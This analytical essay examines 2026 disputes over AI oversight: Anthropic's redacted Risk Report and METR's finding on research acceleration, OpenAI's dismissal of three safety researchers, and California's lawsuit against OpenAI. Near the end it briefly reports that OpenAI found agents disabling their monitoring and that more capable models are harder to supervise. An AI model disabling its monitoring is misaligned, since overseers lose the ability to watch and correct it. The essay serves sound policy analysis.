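The reviewers compared Anthropic's private Risk Report with the public one and found that the public version understated how much research had accelerated. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall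 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately described the central estimate. But readers would naturally take it to mean that the threshold was some way off, when Anthropic's own staff thought the company might have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

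The dispute also exposes a weakness in the threshold. METR's main estimate in November was that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When a duty depends on whether the estimate is above or below 2, whoever chooses the method can strongly influence whether the duty applies. A safer rule would apply the duty once the plausible range includes 2.

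Outside review may have had some effect. In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but the timing does not prove that the review changed Anthropic's judgement.

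The main objection to the November assessment is that outsiders cannot check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

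Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them because there would otherwise have been no report. He supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Some form of compulsory access seems the better solution. A regulator could read the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality, which would protect Anthropic's secrets from competitors and mean that METR was not the only outside observer.

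METR has at least shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on staff who are willing to answer questions. At OpenAI, such work became part of a dispute over the company's rules on sensitive information. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

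*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The fired researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed the letter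 to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before.

Public evidence does not show who is right, because OpenAI has not published the rule, the messages or the findings of its investigation. The known facts are consistent with an employee breaking a reasonable rule while doing assigned work, or with a company using a broad rule to punish work it dislikes.

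A clearer standard would have made the dispute easier to resolve, or might have prevented it. It could read: "Staff assigned to an outside evaluation may share the listed types of information with the named evaluators through the approved channel. If in doubt, they must ask the evaluation lead, who answers within one working day." An employee could follow that rule, and an investigator could check whether someone had broken it. If OpenAI already had such a rule, publishing it would strengthen its case considerably.

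The dismissals could weaken later reviews even if OpenAI was right. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers willing to share information in August. Staff who have since seen coworkers lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR may say less, and an evaluator would struggle to notice what they leave out.

### California's lawsuit

Courts can compel evidence that a company would not give an evaluator. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Xinhua reports that the complaint accuses them of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor experiments adequately and misleading the public about safety.

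The suit relies on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and critical infrastructure. He is asking the court to order OpenAI to change those practices, to require the surrender of any profits from them, and to penalize each defendant up to $2,500 per violation.

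The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 53 or more allegedly undisclosed incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, and by that count they would owe $5 billion for misleading a million users. The court orders may still matter more than the penalties, since a judge could require specific controls and punish OpenAI for not operating them.

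OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson told Boone that since the incident the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The allegations remain unproven.

### Using a company's own policy against it

A published policy is a statement to the public, so a court can treat it as deceptive if the company knew its practice was different. US regulators have long brought such cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Bonta argues similarly that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. For large AI developers, enforcement is more direct under SB 53, which legally requires them to follow their published frameworks.

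An internal standard is different because the public never read it and so could not have been misled, but it can still serve as evidence. If a standard required monitoring and staff ran unmonitored tests, the document would help show that managers knew of the risk and what protection they considered adequate. Courts generally treat such rules as relevant to what was reasonable, but do not treat every breach as unlawful.

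Other states seem to expect to use such documents. Forkast reports that a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve its safety policies and testing procedures, and warned of sanctions if it did not. California also has a binding agreement from 2025, when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and a state can enforce promises in a signed agreement without proving that anyone was deceived. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

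This gives companies a reason to commit to less in writing. A single missed check would make "We check isolation before every test" false, but almost nothing could disprove "We take appropriate steps to isolate tests." Companies were already separating firm commitments from aspirations before the suit, as Anthropic did in February, so a later change in wording would not show that the suit was the cause.

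Vague security promises protect a company less than they may appear to. They do not help against a nuisance claim, which concerns the danger a company creates rather than what it promised. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish some description of their protections. Staff still need a precise internal standard, and a court can order the company to hand it over.

The greater risk may be that developers disclose less. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report on agents that disabled monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. Courts and legislators could counter this by counting prompt, voluntary disclosure towards a lower penalty and concealment towards a higher one.

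A company can also protect itself by publishing results along with its rules. For example, it could write, "We require an isolation check before every test, and last quarter we missed three of 200." That statement is precise, useful to outsiders and hard to call deceptive. To make it honestly, the company has to measure whether the checks were done.
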